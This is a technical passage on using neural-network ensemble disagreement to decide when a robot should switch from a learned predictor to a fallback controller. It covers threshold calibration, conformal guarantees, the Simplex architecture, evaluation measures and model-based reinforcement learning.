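Any five members are a small sample of the networks the training procedure could have produced. Let V(x) be the variance an engineer would find at input x after training an unlimited number of them. The spread s² is an estimate of V. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the quantity

(M − 1) s² / V

follows a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean M − 1 and variance 2(M − 1). It follows that s² equals V on average and that its standard deviation, relative to V, is √(2/(M − 1)). For five members this is √(2/4), or 71%. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* gives the matching figure for the square root of the spread, about 35%. Bringing the 71% down to 10% would take 201 members.

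The same distribution gives a confidence interval for V. With four degrees of freedom, 95% of chi-square values lie between 0.484 and 11.14. In the block example (M − 1)s² is 0.22 cm², so the interval runs from 0.22/11.14 = 0.020 to 0.22/0.484 = 0.45 cm². The upper end is 23 times the lower. As standard deviations, the ends are 0.14 cm and 0.67 cm. A robot working near the edge of a table might be able to tolerate the first but not the second.

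The table assumes that V is the right quantity to compare with the gate's threshold, so errors come only from having few members. A miss means that s² falls below the threshold when V is twice the threshold, and a false alarm means that s² exceeds the threshold when V is half of it.

| Members | Relative standard deviation of s² | Misses when V is twice the threshold | False alarms when V is half the threshold |
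|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 39% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 26% | 9% |
| 11 | 45% | 11% | 3% |
| 21 | 32% | 3% | 0.5% |

Misses are more common than false alarms because the chi-square distribution is skewed, so most samples underestimate the variance somewhat and a few overestimate it by a lot. With five members, the spread falls below the true variance V in 59% of cases. An engineer can lower the threshold to compensate, but this causes more false alarms.

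These percentages assume a normal distribution, but *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* cautions that real members may not behave like ideal Gaussian samples. A small ensemble can also miss rare, extreme members. If one training run in ten produces a network with a wildly different prediction for some input, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing no such network, and its spread would then not reflect that possibility.

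Summing the spread over several outputs can make it less noisy. If D outputs have equal variances and the members disagree about each one independently, the relative standard deviation of the summed spread falls to √(2/(D(M − 1))), which is 22% for ten outputs and five members. The reduction can be smaller in practice because outputs of the same network tend to deviate together, and ten perfectly correlated outputs contain no more information about V than one.

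### Why the noise does not average out over time

A robot may run its gate ten times a second, but averaging the spread over consecutive checks does little to reduce its noise. The noise comes from training, and the members' weights don't change afterwards, so the same input always produces the same five predictions and the same s². Similar inputs produce similar predictions. Averaging a hundred readings from a noisy thermometer would make the error ten times smaller, but only if the readings' errors were independent.

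Suppose the five members happen to agree on pushes at around 0.8 m/s, where the members of most other ensembles from the same procedure would disagree. The gate will then keep the learned predictor for such pushes every time. The 26% in the table is therefore closer to the share of such situations that a given ensemble will always misjudge than to a risk that the robot takes afresh at each step. Training five new members changes which situations are misjudged. Requiring several high readings in a row, as the chemistry-lab system does, filters out flicker from the camera but does not correct this error.

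Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute than an ensemble and can produce more samples without further training. It uses one network and switches off a random selection of its units on each pass, so an engineer can get more samples by running it more often. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* shows the effect of adding passes for the airflow around a wing. The map of uncertainty from five passes had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the map from 40 passes, and 20 passes raised this to 0.98. The correlation with the actual error also rose, from 0.57 with five passes to 0.66 with 40. More passes give a steadier estimate of how much one network's predictions vary under dropout, but finding out what a separately trained network would predict requires training another ensemble member.

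### How random outcomes leak into the spread

With a finite dataset, the spread reflects some of the randomness in the outcome as well as lack of knowledge, even though the law of total variance appears to put the two in separate terms.

Consider pushes at 0.4 m/s. Suppose their distances scatter with a variance of 0.30 cm², and the data contain n of them. A network that fits well predicts roughly their average. Each bootstrap resample contains a different selection of these pushes, so each member arrives at a slightly different average, and the variance between those averages is roughly

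s² ≈ σ² / n

With six pushes, the spread is about 0.05 cm², nearly the value in the example. If the scatter were 0.03 cm² instead, six pushes at the same speed would give a spread of 0.005 cm², a tenth as large.

The spread is correctly higher after six noisy pushes than after six precise ones, because the noisy pushes leave the average less certain. Recording more pushes would reduce the spread in both cases. A high spread therefore doesn't prove that the input is unfamiliar. A gate with one threshold for all inputs will use the fallback more often where outcomes are noisy, even if the training data cover those inputs as well as any others.

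In ensembles that vary only the seed, all members train on the same six outcomes. If those happened to be long slides, every member predicts too long a distance, and the spread doesn't reflect this shared error. Noise in the outcomes affects the spread only to the extent that large networks fit individual noisy points differently.

### How well the two uncertainties separate in experiments

In the first large test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve methods, including deep ensembles, on the ImageNet photographs. The results were discouraging. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, which suggests that they largely measure the same thing. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

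Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so networks train on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attribute the rest to the formulas. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's confidence and a measure of how far an image lies from the training data.

Aldomà and colleagues found the same pattern in an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Epistemic uncertainty rose along with aleatoric uncertainty. It was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a gate that used only disagreement would have had trouble telling the two apart.

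But a high correlation doesn't prove that a formula has failed. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that if hard images are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, good estimates of the two uncertainties must correlate. They therefore changed one uncertainty at a time, training on as little as 1% of the data to add epistemic uncertainty and shuffling the labels of a growing share of the training examples to add aleatoric uncertainty. They then measured how closely each estimate followed the resulting loss of accuracy.

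The epistemic estimate was better than the aleatoric one. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.015 with the loss of accuracy from shuffled labels, while the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.947 with the loss of accuracy from having less data. Ideally, both would be zero. This is fairly encouraging for a gate that uses disagreement alone, but less so for one that subtracts the noise estimate or divides by it.

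The result depends heavily on how the members are trained. De Jong and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed very little, and both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. When the networks were trained from scratch, the correlation between shuffled labels and the epistemic estimate was only 0.31. Robotics groups often start from pretrained vision networks, so they can't assume the ImageNet result applies to them. The experiments also measured averages over whole datasets, while a gate has to work on single inputs.

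An engineer can run a similar test on the block by adding random errors to the recorded distances, retraining, and measuring how much the spread grows. For such tests, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes dividing the percentage increase in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage increase in aleatoric uncertainty, and treats a ratio above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination. That threshold is too strict for the block. By the approximation s² ≈ σ²/n, doubling the noise variance should double the spread, so even a perfect estimate would have a ratio of 1.

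Determining how much correlation is legitimate requires cases where the true uncertainties are known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built such cases for regression, the kind of problem the block presents. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from known families of functions with known noise. They could then calculate which functions were still plausible given the data, and how much those functions varied at each input.

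The true epistemic variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Their estimates had a slightly lower correlation, 0.36 in ordinary neural ensembles and 0.35 in ensembles trained on resampled data. By this measure, the estimates mix the two uncertainties less than the ImageNet benchmark suggested. But the correlation in the ordinary ensembles rose to 0.53 when the noise output had a different mathematical form.

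Across the 17 methods in the study, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The methods whose two estimates were least correlated with each other were not always the most accurate. Wizgall and colleagues also compared the estimates with the learned predictor's expected excess error, which includes its systematic mistakes as well as the variation among plausible functions. Every method's estimates followed this excess error less closely than they followed the variation alone.

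## Setting the threshold and making the switch

Whether to use the learned predictor or the fallback depends on the errors of both, but the ensemble's spread gives only partial information about the learned predictor's errors and none about the fallback's. Engineers therefore need other information to set the threshold, such as recorded outcomes, an estimate of the consequences of each choice, or a set of runs known to have gone well.

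### The ideal gate

Let R_L(x) be the learned predictor's expected loss on input x, R_F(x) the fallback's, and c the cost of calling the fallback, such as a person's time. The total loss over many inputs is lowest if the gate makes the cheaper choice for each one, which means using the fallback whenever

R_L(x) > R_F(x) + c

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, for a pair of classifiers, the second should take over when its probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than c. They also show that limiting how often the system may call the second classifier is equivalent to choosing some value of c. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the gap between c and the difference in the two probabilities, so it does little harm when that gap is small.

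If the loss is squared error, the learned predictor's side has three parts, averaged over the ensembles that the same training procedure could have produced:

R_L(x) = σ²(x) + b²(x) + V(x)/M

The first part, σ², is the randomness of the outcome. The second is the square of the shared error b, the distance between the true mean outcome and the average prediction of an unlimited number of members. The last part is V/M, where V is the variance between members and M is the number of members averaged. The spread estimates V, so it directly measures only this last part. With five members and a spread of 0.055 cm², the last part is 0.011 cm².

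The spread gives no information about R_F either. The randomness σ² affects both predictors equally and cancels out of the comparison, so a gate that included it only in the learned predictor's error would switch too often. A threshold on the spread can work well only if the shared error tends to be large where the spread is large and the fallback's error doesn't grow with it.

### A threshold for the block

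An engineer can check both conditions on pushes kept out of training. For each push, she computes the spread, the squared error of the ensemble's average and the squared error of the friction formula. Suppose the floor is even enough that outcomes scatter very little, and a straight line fits the learned predictor's errors, in cm²:

squared error ≈ 0.05 + 4 × spread

Suppose also that the formula's squared error averages 0.30 cm² whatever the spread, and that using it carries no penalty. The model's and the formula's expected squared errors are equal when 0.05 + 4 × spread = 0.30, so the threshold is a spread of 0.0625 cm².

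The slope of 4 is twenty times the 1/5 that the V/M term alone would produce. Almost all of the rise comes from shared error that happens to be larger where the members disagree more. This is a pattern in one set of pushes with one training procedure, so the engineer has to refit the line if either changes.

The earlier five predictions have a spread of 0.055 cm², for which the line gives an expected squared error of 0.27 cm². This is below the threshold of 0.30 cm², so the gate keeps the learned predictor. The spread is 0.0075 cm² below the value at which the gate switches, while the standard deviation of a five-member spread is 71% of its value, or about 0.039 cm² here. If the fifth member had predicted 2.54 cm instead of 2.50 cm, the gate would have switched.

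A mistake this close to the threshold adds little error, because the expected squared error is 0.27 cm² for the learned predictor and 0.30 cm² for the fallback. Mistakes farther from the threshold add more. Suppose an ensemble with unlimited members would have a variance of 0.125 cm², twice the threshold, and the same line relates that variance to expected squared error. The learned predictor's expected squared error is then 0.55 cm². A five-member gate keeps the learned predictor in 26% of such situations, which adds 0.25 cm² to the expected squared error each time.

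Noise in the spread also flattens the fitted line, because some pushes with small errors get a high spread by chance. The engineer should therefore fit the line using the same number of ensemble members that the gate will use.

### When the fallback is also worse on hard inputs

Fast pushes are hard for the network to predict if the training data contain few of them. They can be hard for the formula too, as Kloss and colleagues found when objects kept sliding after the pusher had lost contact. Suppose the formula's expected squared error is 0.20 + 3 × spread instead of a constant 0.30. It then equals the network's at a spread of 0.15 cm², more than twice the old threshold. At a spread of 0.10 cm², the old gate would switch from the network, with an expected squared error of 0.45, to the formula, with 0.50. If the formula's slope were 5, the formula would be worse than the network at every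 spread and the gate should never switch.

Jitkrittum and colleagues work out when a gate can ignore the fallback's error. They study classifiers that hand an input to a second model when their own confidence is low, but the reasoning also applies to spread. Such a gate can match the ideal one if the first model's chance of being right ranks inputs in the same order as its advantage over the second model does. This holds, for example, if the second model is equally accurate on all inputs.

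A gate based only on the first model fails if the second model is a specialist that does well on only some kinds of input, because the gate will also send the specialist inputs that the first model handles better. It can also fail if some labels are random, since both models then do equally badly and calling the second wastes compute. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore trains a gate to recognise cases in which the small model is wrong and the large one is right.

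### Quantiles and costs

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to compute the spread on a few hundred familiar pushes that the members did not train on and take the 95th percentile. The gate will then use the fallback on about 5% of familiar pushes. This method requires no recorded outcomes, but it sets only how often the gate switches, without accounting for whether switching reduces the error. If the 95th percentile is 0.02 cm², the gate will replace some predictions with an expected squared error of about 0.13 cm² with those of a formula whose expected squared error is 0.30 cm².

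A cost calculation takes the consequences into account. Suppose a block that falls off the table costs €50 and having a person check costs €2. If the person always prevents the fall, the gate should request a check whenever the probability of a fall exceeds 2/50, or 4%. If 1% of blocks fall despite the check, the limit rises to 5%. The engineer then uses past runs to find the spread at which falls become that frequent. This requires records of failures, although ensemble gates were meant to work without them.

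Setting a threshold can also take many labelled records. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used up to 1,000 labelled images to set thresholds on five scores from a single image classifier, not an ensemble. The aim was 95% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted predictions were wrong. With all 1,000 images, a threshold on the entropy of the network's probabilities accepted the predictions for 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those predictions were wrong. With 250 images, no threshold met the requirement for two of the five scores.

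If 5% of accepted predictions were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 of them would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. An engineer testing a single threshold therefore needs at least 59 accepted cases with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and correcting for that many attempts raises the minimum to 171. Unlike setting the threshold at a quantile of the spread, this procedure limits misses, but only while new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

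### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration*, an application of split conformal prediction, gives a quantile a guarantee that holds for any distribution of the spread. Robotics groups typically apply it to whole runs of a task:

1. Collect n successful runs of the learned predictor that played no part in its training.
2. Record the highest spread in each run.
3. Choose the acceptable rate of false alarms, α, for example 5%.
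4. Sort the n values from lowest to highest and use number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In use, switch to the fallback whenever the spread exceeds the threshold.

The probability that the gate interrupts a new successful run is at most α if the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the new run and the calibration runs is equally likely. The new run's highest spread is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and an α of 5%, so k is 19 and the threshold is the largest of the 19 values. The highest spread of a twentieth successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold.

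With 18 runs, k would still be 19, but there is no nineteenth value. The threshold is then infinite, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, so the gate would never switch. With more runs, the rule differs only slightly from an ordinary percentile. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) calibrates on 50 runs, for which k is 49 and the false-alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. The ordinary 95th percentile would be the 48th value, with a rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary percentile, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate. By a bound in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), the corrected rule's false-alarm rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below α if no values tie, so the rule is not very conservative.

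*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. The interruption rate from a particular set can be higher. If none of the 19 calibration runs has a value in the top 10% for successful runs, even the largest value is low enough that the gate interrupts more than 10% of successful runs, over twice the intended rate. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, which is about one calibration set in seven.

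Calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. If a gate ignored the spread and drew a random number in each run, the procedure would still hold false alarms to 5%, but the gate would catch only about 5% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that a guarantee about detecting failures would require either failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions.

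*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) shows how much the misses can vary. Its gate combines a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images are with the entropy of the robot's proposed movements. Römer, Kobras and colleagues calibrated the gate on 10 or 50 successful runs per task and averaged the results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted |
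|---|---|---|
| One value for the whole run | 59% | 13% |
| A band that follows the typical course of a run | 72% | 16% |
| A separate quantile for each time step | 91% | 35% |

The separate quantiles don't guarantee a false-alarm rate for a whole run, because each time step adds another chance of a false alarm. The other two thresholds do have that guarantee, but they interrupted more successful runs than the limits allowed. The tests included altered objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also reused training runs for calibration, although the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

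Exchangeability often fails in practice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, and changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour as reasons the guaranteed error rate may not hold after deployment. If new lighting raises the spread on every push, the gate will interrupt far more than 5% of successful runs, even if the engineer calibrated it carefully under the old lighting.

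One response is to include altered conditions in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this for a failure detector that uses a robot network's internal signals, adding runs with extra objects in view or reworded instructions. For one network on a real robot, changing only the calibration data raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, from 0.41 to 0.45. This gain is small, and an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, since more than half the runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with the original ones, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

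### Learning the threshold by trial and error

An engineer with a good simulator can search for the threshold that gives the best results. In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) trained a network to imitate an expert controller, which took back control when the network's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and a noise output, but their way of choosing the threshold would also work for an ensemble.

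Their search draws candidate thresholds from a normal distribution and tries each in simulation. It keeps those with the highest rewards, fits a new normal distribution to them and repeats. A reward for success alone would lead to a threshold of zero, since the expert is better at the task. They therefore add one point for every time step the network is in control. Success earns as many points as there are steps in the whole run, so a failure always loses more points than keeping the network in control can add. The search thus favours the highest threshold at which the expert still takes over in time.

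Lee, Saigol and Theodorou tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, changing the cart's mass partway through, and on a simulated car that encountered an unfamiliar obstacle. The learned thresholds for the cart lay between the values that led to failure and those that led to success. Unlike calibration on successful runs, the search counts misses, but only those that follow from the simulated disturbances. It also favors high thresholds, which leaves little margin for a disturbance that develops faster than the simulated ones.

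### Switching or mixing

The gate can also mix the two predictions:

prediction = w(x) × learned prediction + (1 − w(x)) × fallback prediction

A hard switch gives the learned model a weight of either 0 or 1, but a mixture of the two predictions can use any weight in between. If the two errors are uncorrelated and the outcomes have little noise, the best weight for the learned model is w = R_F / (R_L + R_F). For the block with a spread of 0.055 cm², R_L is 0.27 and R_F is 0.30, so w is 0.53. The mixture's expected squared error is 0.27 × 0.30 / 0.57, or 0.14 cm², about half that of either prediction alone. A small change in the spread changes the weight only slightly, so noise in the spread matters less than it does with a hard switch, where it can change which model is used.

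Mixing the two predictions helps less if both tend to be wrong in the same direction, and it is often unsuitable for actions. If the network would steer left around an obstacle and the fallback would steer right, the average leads straight into it. A proof that the fallback controller is safe also does not cover an average of its commands with the network's. Most systems that hand control to a proven controller or a person therefore use a hard switch.

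### Rapid switching and how to prevent it

If the spread hovers around 0.0625 cm², a hard switch may change controllers at every check, which engineers call *chattering*. Chattering makes movements jerky and can destabilise a system that either controller alone would keep stable, because each may let deviations grow briefly before reducing them.

A common fix is *hysteresis*, which means using two thresholds. The gate might switch to the fallback when the spread rises above 0.0625 cm² and return to the learned predictor only when it falls below 0.04 cm². *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a band guarantees a minimum time between switches in the systems it studies. If the spread can change by at most 0.1 cm² per second, crossing this band takes at least 0.225 seconds. But a spread computed from camera images can jump when an object comes into view,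 and the band then doesn't guarantee any minimum time between switches.

The other cure is a *minimum dwell time*, a period during which the gate may not switch again. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) derives how long it must be. Suppose that under any of the controllers, a deviation is at most κρᵏ times its original size after k steps, where ρ is less than 1. The factor κ allows for temporary growth. For every deviation to have shrunk before the next switch, the dwell time τ must satisfy κρ^τ < 1, or

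τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

If κ is 3 and ρ is 0.9, the gate must wait at least 11 steps. This calculation assumes that every controller is stable, but whether a learned controller is stable is often unknown.

*Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) drops that assumption for linear systems. Its gate switches to a stable fallback when the system's state is further from its target than a threshold allows, and keeps the fallback in control for a fixed number of steps, the dwell time. Lu and Mo prove that the long-run cost stays finite even if the learned controller is unstable. In their simulated example, the learned controller alone made the state grow exponentially. With the gate and a dwell time of one step, the state oscillated around the threshold, but with 30 steps, the gate switched once and the system settled.

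The waiting rule can also apply only to switching back to the learned controller. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), a data-driven controller regains control only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. The system can still switch to the fallback immediately when danger appears, and the learned controller resumes from a better starting position.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

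Suppose the arm pushes the block towards the table's edge at 0.5 m/s and the fallback is to stop the arm. The block then slides another 4.2 cm. If the spread first exceeds its threshold when the block is 3 cm from the edge, the gate switches correctly but too late to stop the block before the edge. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou saw a similar problem in their driving simulator, where the network's uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal".

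The *Simplex architecture*, a design from runtime assurance, combines an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a backup controller that performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground.

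*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the *recoverable region* as the set of states from which the proven controller can still keep the system safe. For a rover whose fallback is to brake, these are the states in which its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The decision module switches when the advanced controller's next command would take the system out of this region.

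The block's stopping distance is 4.2 cm. If the gate checks ten times a second, the block moves 5 cm between checks. The arm must therefore stop at the first check that finds the block less than 9.2 cm from the edge, however well the ensemble's members agree. The stopping distance depends on the friction coefficient, so the block may still slide past the edge if the floor has less friction than assumed.

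The spread may give a reason to switch early, while the recoverable region sets the latest time that switching still works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the safety conditions hold.

In the traditional design, the proven controller stays in charge after a switch. Phan and colleagues return control to the learned controller if a simulation shows that it would not trigger another switch within a set number of steps. Alternatively, they return control once the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Both conditions require more than the absence of a reason to switch, so they also prevent chattering.

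The usual design requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The fallback can then be a controller that works well but is hard to verify, such as another neural network.

### Measuring the value of a switch

Researchers evaluate gates with several measures, and most of them leave out the fallback.

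| Measure | Definition | Includes the fallback's error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | How closely the order of inputs by spread matches their order by error, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) | No |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher spread than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance | No |
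| Risk-coverage curve | The average error of the predictions the gate keeps, plotted against the share it keeps | No |
| Referral gain | The average loss without the gate minus the average loss of the whole system with it, including the cost of calling the fallback | Yes |

Rank correlation and AUROC assess the spread without using a threshold, so a gate can have a good AUROC and still make bad decisions. In one of Lee and Har's tests with altered objects, the entropy of a robot's proposed movements had an AUROC of 0.848. But with the threshold carried over from the original objects, its balanced accuracy was only 0.537, little better than chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Lee and Har's own score, the disagreement among slightly altered copies of one network, had an AUROC of 0.958 and a balanced accuracy of 0.893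 in the same test.

AUROC also does not measure the learned predictor's accuracy, whereas risk-coverage curves depend on it. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that an ensemble can have a better risk-coverage curve than a single network just because it makes fewer errors, even if it detects them no better.

Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to high-confidence failures. It proposes dividing the number of undetected failures by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. If a gate accepts 80 of 100 predictions and four of those are wrong, the usual risk is 5% and the new measure is 4%. Averaging the new measure over all thresholds changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

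Only the referral gain measures the value of a switch. Suppose the learned predictor's squared error is 0.10 cm² on eight pushes and 0.50 cm² on two, and those two have the highest spread. The AUROC is 1, and removing the two pushes lowers the average error from 0.18 to 0.10 cm². But the system still needs predictions for those two. If the fallback's squared error on them is 0.70 cm², switching raises the average over all ten to 0.22 cm², so the gain is −0.04 cm². If it is 0.30 cm², switching lowers the average to 0.14 cm², and the gain is +0.04 cm².

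Jitkrittum and colleagues use a *deferral curve*, which plots the error of the whole system against the share of inputs sent to the second model. A useful baseline is a gate that sends the same share at random. If the fallback's squared error is 0.30 cm² on every push, sending it two of the ten pushes at random gives an average squared error of about 0.20 cm², which is worse than never switching.

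## Planning with a learned model: when to stop trusting a rollout

A robot may need several pushes to bring a block to its goal, and the best first push depends on the ones that follow. To plan ahead, the robot can use a network that predicts the next *state* (here the block's position and angle) from the current state and an action. The planner feeds each predicted state back into the network, producing a chain of predictions called a *rollout*. It makes rollouts for many sequences of pushes and compares their total *reward*, a score for how well the task went.

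A learned model can also supply practice data for a *policy*, a network that maps each state directly to an action. Researchers call both uses model-based reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn only from actions the robot has actually taken.

The learned predictor here is the model of the environment, and the fallback is seldom a second model. The system may instead use real experience, a shorter rollout or a deliberately low estimate of the reward. Most of these systems make the switch while a policy is being trained, so failing to catch a bad prediction adds a false example to the training data, and a false alarm discards a useful one.

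### Compounding and exploited errors

Suppose the model misplaces the block by up to 0.1 cm on each push, and each push multiplies the error already present by L. After H pushes the error can reach

e_H = 0.1 × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) cm

If earlier errors carry over unchanged (L = 1), the error after ten pushes can reach 1 cm. If L is 1.2, for instance because an off-centre push turns the block and makes the next push more off-centre, the error can reach 2.6 cm. If L is 0.8, as when the arm pushes the block along a rail that straightens it, the error stays below 0.5 cm. The error in real rollouts can be larger than these figures, because a drifted prediction may lie outside the training data, where the model adds a larger error at each step.

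Planning adds another problem because the sequence of pushes with the highest predicted reward may be one that the model overrates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. If 1,000 sequences are equally good and the model's scores for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will look about 3.2 points better than it is, on average. In simulations described in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021), the planner found actions that made a humanoid float in midair in the learned model, and in a ball-and-cup game the predicted ball could pass through the top of the cup.

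Because a planner exploits its model's errors, prediction error on recorded data is a poor guide to how useful the model is for planning. When Lutter and colleagues trained models to predict more steps ahead, the prediction error kept falling, but planning worked best with models trained on three to five steps. Exploitation also makes a threshold set on ordinary pushes unreliable, because the planner's inputs are no longer a random sample of such pushes and so don't meet the exchangeability condition that conformal calibration needs.

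### Planning with all members at once

Chua and colleagues used disagreement without any gate. Their planner, called PETS, works as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of the current real state, called particles, and assign each to one of the five members.
2. For a candidate sequence of actions, move each particle forward with random draws from its member's predicted distribution.
3. Score the sequence by the total reward, averaged over the particles.
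4. Draw new candidates close to the best ones and repeat.
5. Carry out only the first action of the winning sequence, observe the real state and start again.

With P particles, the score of a sequence is

score = (1/P) Σ_p Σ_t r(s_t^p, a_t)

where s_t^p is the state of particle p at step t, a_t is the action and r is the reward. Nothing is switched off here. Disagreement matters only through the rewards. If four members predict that the block reaches its goal, worth 10 points, and the fifth predicts that it falls off the table, at a cost of 50, the average is −2 and a dull plan worth 3 points wins. Real experience replaces the predicted state after every action, so the errors of one rollout don't carry over into the next plan.

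On the half-cheetah task, PETS needed 125 times less data than proximal policy optimization, a widely used model-free method. The ensemble was not the only reason for its strong results. When Chua and colleagues compared types of model across their tasks, ensembles of networks with noise outputs ranked first, but single networks with a noise output ranked above ensembles without one.

Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, also widen the prediction when ensemble members disagree. They merge the members' predictions into one normal distribution with the ensemble's total variance and calculate the expected value of the next state exactly instead of by sampling. As observations became noisier, their method stayed stable, while versions that sampled or used only the mean prediction got worse.

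Higher variance in a prediction can raise a plan's expected value as well as lower it, so it does not always make a planner more cautious. Suppose the value of a position is exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the goal in centimetres. If the prediction is centred on the goal, raising its variance from 0 to 3 cm² halves the expected value. If it is centred 3 cm away, the same increase raises the expected value from 0.01 to 0.16. A planner can therefore prefer a plan for which the ensemble members' predictions differ over one that they all predict will miss the goal.

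### Weighting rollouts of different lengths

Many methods learn a *value function*, a network that estimates the total future reward from a given state. Its training needs target values, and a model can help to produce them. For a rollout of i steps that begins after a recorded step, the target is

T_i = r + γr̂₁ + … + γ^i r̂_i + γ^(i+1) V̂(ŝ_i)

Here r is the recorded reward, the r̂ terms are the rewards predicted along the rollout, ŝ_i is the rollout's last state, and V̂ is the current value estimate. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. T₀ uses the recorded step and the value estimate, without the model.

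Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, mixed targets of all lengths up to a maximum. Their method, STEVE, trains four dynamics models, four reward models and four value networks, which together give up to 64 versions of each target. Its weights are

w_i = (1/Var T_i) / Σ_j (1/Var T_j)

If the targets for zero, one and two steps have variances of 4, 1 and 2, the two targets that use the model get 86% of the weight. If the model is poor and the variances of those two targets rise to 40 and 100, their share drops to 12%. Long rollouts then have little influence, and the combined target depends mostly on real experience and the existing value estimate.

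On the most complex task tested, a simulated humanoid, the weight STEVE gave to targets that used the model fell to almost nothing soon after training began, while on most other tasks it stayed near 50%. STEVE was the only method tested that learned much within five million frames on the hardest tasks, including this one. Since it hardly used the model on the humanoid, some of its advantage over the plain model-free learner there may have come from its several value networks.

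Buckman and colleagues also tested whether the weighting itself mattered. When they kept the same ensembles but weighted all rollout lengths equally, the agent learned quickly at first, but the model-free learner soon overtook it. Only the version with variance weights both learned faster and performed better in the end. They ran each experiment just twice, but the results are fairly direct evidence that the variance weights helped, because both versions used the same ensembles.

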